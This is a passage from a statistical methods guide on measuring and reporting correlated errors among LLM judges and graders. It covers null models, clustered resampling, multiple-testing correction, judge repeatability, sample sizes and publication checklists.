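*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shuffled each judge's errors among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. From these shuffles, it estimated that difficulty accounts for only about 0.06 of the average phi. None of the 10,000 shuffles produced an average phi near the observed 0.391. However, the shuffles mixed items with different correct labels, so some of the excess could come from the judges' shared tendency to answer "contradiction".

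Ding used the fourth kind of null model to compare GPT-4.1's wrong answers with those of three Claude models. This null model shuffles answers between questions but keeps each model's own distribution of wrong letters, so it accounts for habits such as GPT-4.1's tendency to avoid D. It gave expected match rates of 27% to 38%. The p-values were 0.003 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.005 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Opus 4.7. This rules out shared letter habits as the explanation for the Haiku and Sonnet results. Those models may still have matched GPT-4.1 because some questions had a tempting wrong option, since the shuffle removes that effect from the expected rates.

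A test cannot detect anything if its null model holds too much of the observed data fixed. If the analyst divides the items into so many difficulty levels that each contains only one item, shuffling within levels changes nothing, and every result looks like chance.

Klein and colleagues instead build their null model by simulation. They repeatedly generate marks for two independent models and calculate error consistency each time. They also vary the two accuracies within the range the data allow, since the observed accuracies are estimates.

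### Items that share a source

Two hundred sentences from one essay contain less information than 200 sentences from 200 essays. In the legal part of *FindTheFlaws*, graders judged 419 sentences, all from arguments about ten questions. A grader that misunderstands one question may misjudge dozens of sentences.

Recchia and colleagues allowed for this by resampling in clusters, keeping everything from one question together. o3-mini was right on 71.8% of the legal sentences, with a clustered interval from 58% to 85%. Treating the sentences as independent would narrow the interval to 68% to 76%. A sample of about 43 independent sentences, a tenth of the real number, would be expected to give an interval as wide as the clustered one.

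The same precaution applies to the science set, where each of the 191 questions appears with one sound and one flawed solution. An analyst should draw whole questions, keeping both solutions and both graders' verdicts on each.

Data can also be clustered in more than one way. Ding's 5,300 rows of results cover only 394 questions and come from 53 participants who wrote their own prompts. Ding resampled by participant and, separately, by question. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.20, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.33 by participant and 0.09 to 0.32 by question. The intervals are nearly the same, which is reassuring, but neither accounts for both kinds of clustering at once.

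### Pairs that share a model

Fifteen models form 105 pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations. Each model belongs to 14 of them, so one unusual model can affect many pairs.

Gorbett and colleagues allowed for the dependence between pairs that share a model when they compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. They shuffled the family labels among the models, so relabeling a model affected all of its pairs at once. For mass-mean probes, this gave a p-value of 0.006 for the difference in average error correlation. They also report a t-statistic of −5.0 for this difference, which would mean a p-value of about one in a million if all 498 combinations of pair and dataset were independent.

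The conclusion holds in that case, but not always. Chen tested whether less correlated groups of three models gain more from voting, using all 455 groups from a pool of 15. With accuracy held fixed, a 0.1 lower correlation was associated with a 1.3-point larger gain from voting. An ordinary bootstrap gave an interval for this effect that was about three times too narrow. Chen's corrected interval, based on leaving out one model at a time, runs from −0.7 to 3.4 points. An interval a third as wide would have excluded zero and made the effect look established.

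### Many pairs tested at once

If none of the 105 pairs had related errors, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about five. Holm's correction guards against this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. Applied to Ding's three comparisons between GPT-4.1 and Claude, it raises p-values of 0.003 and 0.005 to 0.009 and 0.010, so both remain significant. Ding used the correction on a different set of twelve correlations, and all stayed significant.

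The correction requires researchers to count every test they ran, including those they later dropped. Ding chose two of the study's main comparisons after seeing earlier results and therefore calls their p-values descriptive.

Choosing the best-looking pair causes the same problem without any formal test. The complementary table has a phi of −0.17 on 200 items, which gives a p-value of about 0.014 if A and B were the only pair examined. But among 105 pairs with unrelated errors, the lowest phi would typically be about −0.18, so someone who searched all 105 for the most complementary pair would probably find one this good by luck. Choosing the pair on half of the items and measuring its overlap on the other half avoids this.

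### One model run twice

Two graders can disagree on an item even if there is no lasting difference between them, because models don't always give the same verdict when they grade the same item again. The natural baseline for disagreement between graders is how often a single grader's verdict changes on regrading.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Two runs still disagreed on 6.4% of the prompts on average. All the disagreements were on ten close calls, where two runs differed about a third of the time, but the same model won overall in every run.

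Lowering the temperature makes verdicts change less often, but the effect is larger for some graders than for others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), reducing it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process requests.

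If two graders had the same tendencies on every item, they would disagree as often as two runs of one of them. So if two graders disagree on 8% of items, and two runs of either one disagree on 7%, most of the disagreement between the graders may be noise. Adding the second grader would then expose few errors that rerunning the first wouldn't.

Identical reruns are a minimum baseline, because they don't test changes that shouldn't affect the verdict but do. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 15 judges on two benchmarks. The smallest, Qwen 3 8B, was the most repeatable on both, scoring at least 0.98 out of 1. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of items in one benchmark and 37% in the other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 3.5% and 2.0%.

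Noise also lowers phi between different models. Chen found that errors in separate runs of the strongest model on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.80, so phi was below 1 even when a model was compared with itself. Errors by different models of similar accuracy correlated at 0.42. If the other models are about as repeatable as the strongest one, dividing 0.42 by 0.80 gives 0.53 as an estimate of the correlation between the models' underlying chances of error. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation.

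Averaging several runs reduces the noise. In Wang's HumanEval example, averaging with paired data lowers the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't reduce the uncertainty from having only 164 problems, which would remain even if each model gave the same answers on every run.

### How many items to label

For a percentage such as the both-wrong rate, the number of items needed for a margin of m either way is:

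items = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / m²

To have an 80% chance of detecting that errors are related, at the 5% level, the requirement is roughly:

items = 7.85 / phi²

Here are some results from these formulas and the corresponding ones for phi and McNemar's test:

| Aim | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a both-wrong rate of 15% to within 5 points | 200 |
| Estimate the same rate to within 2 points | 1,200 |
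| Estimate a phi of 0.58 to within 0.1 | 360 |
| Detect a phi of 0.3 | 90 |
| Detect a phi of 0.1, or of −0.1 | 790 |
| Detect a 5-point difference in accuracy, if the graders differ in correctness on 15% of items | 470 |
| Detect the same difference, if they differ on 35% | 1,100 |

Detecting strong correlation therefore takes relatively few labels, while establishing that two graders' errors are mildly complementary takes several times as many. All these numbers assume independent items and could be ten times as high with clusters like those in the legal set. They also apply to each group of items separately, so a user worried mainly about both graders passing flawed work needs that many flawed solutions.

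For other designs, Klein and colleagues suggest simulating the data with their model of copying. To imitate the correlated table, the simulation makes A's marks right 80% of the time. B copies 62.5% of them and gets the rest right two-thirds of the time. B is then right on 75% of items, and both graders are wrong on 15%. Before anyone pays for labels, repeating the simulation with different numbers of items shows how wide the interval will be.

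### What to publish

Most of these checks are impossible to run on summary figures. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed Brain-Score, they had to reconstruct approximate intervals because nobody had stored the models' individual responses. A report on two or more graders should include:

- **The item-level marks**, with one row per item and run. Each row needs an item identifier, the source it came from, the answer key's label, and each model's raw reply, verdict and mark. Readers can calculate every other measure from this file.
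- The number of missing or unreadable answers for each model, separately for sound and flawed items, and the rule for handling them.
- The four joint counts for each pair, again separately for sound and flawed items, with the all-wrong count if there are more than two models.
- An interval for each measure of overlap, stating whether the resampling was by item, source or model.
- The null model behind any claim that errors coincide more than expected, and the number of pairs examined.
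- Each grader's rate of disagreement with itself on the same items, along with the model version, prompt and temperature.
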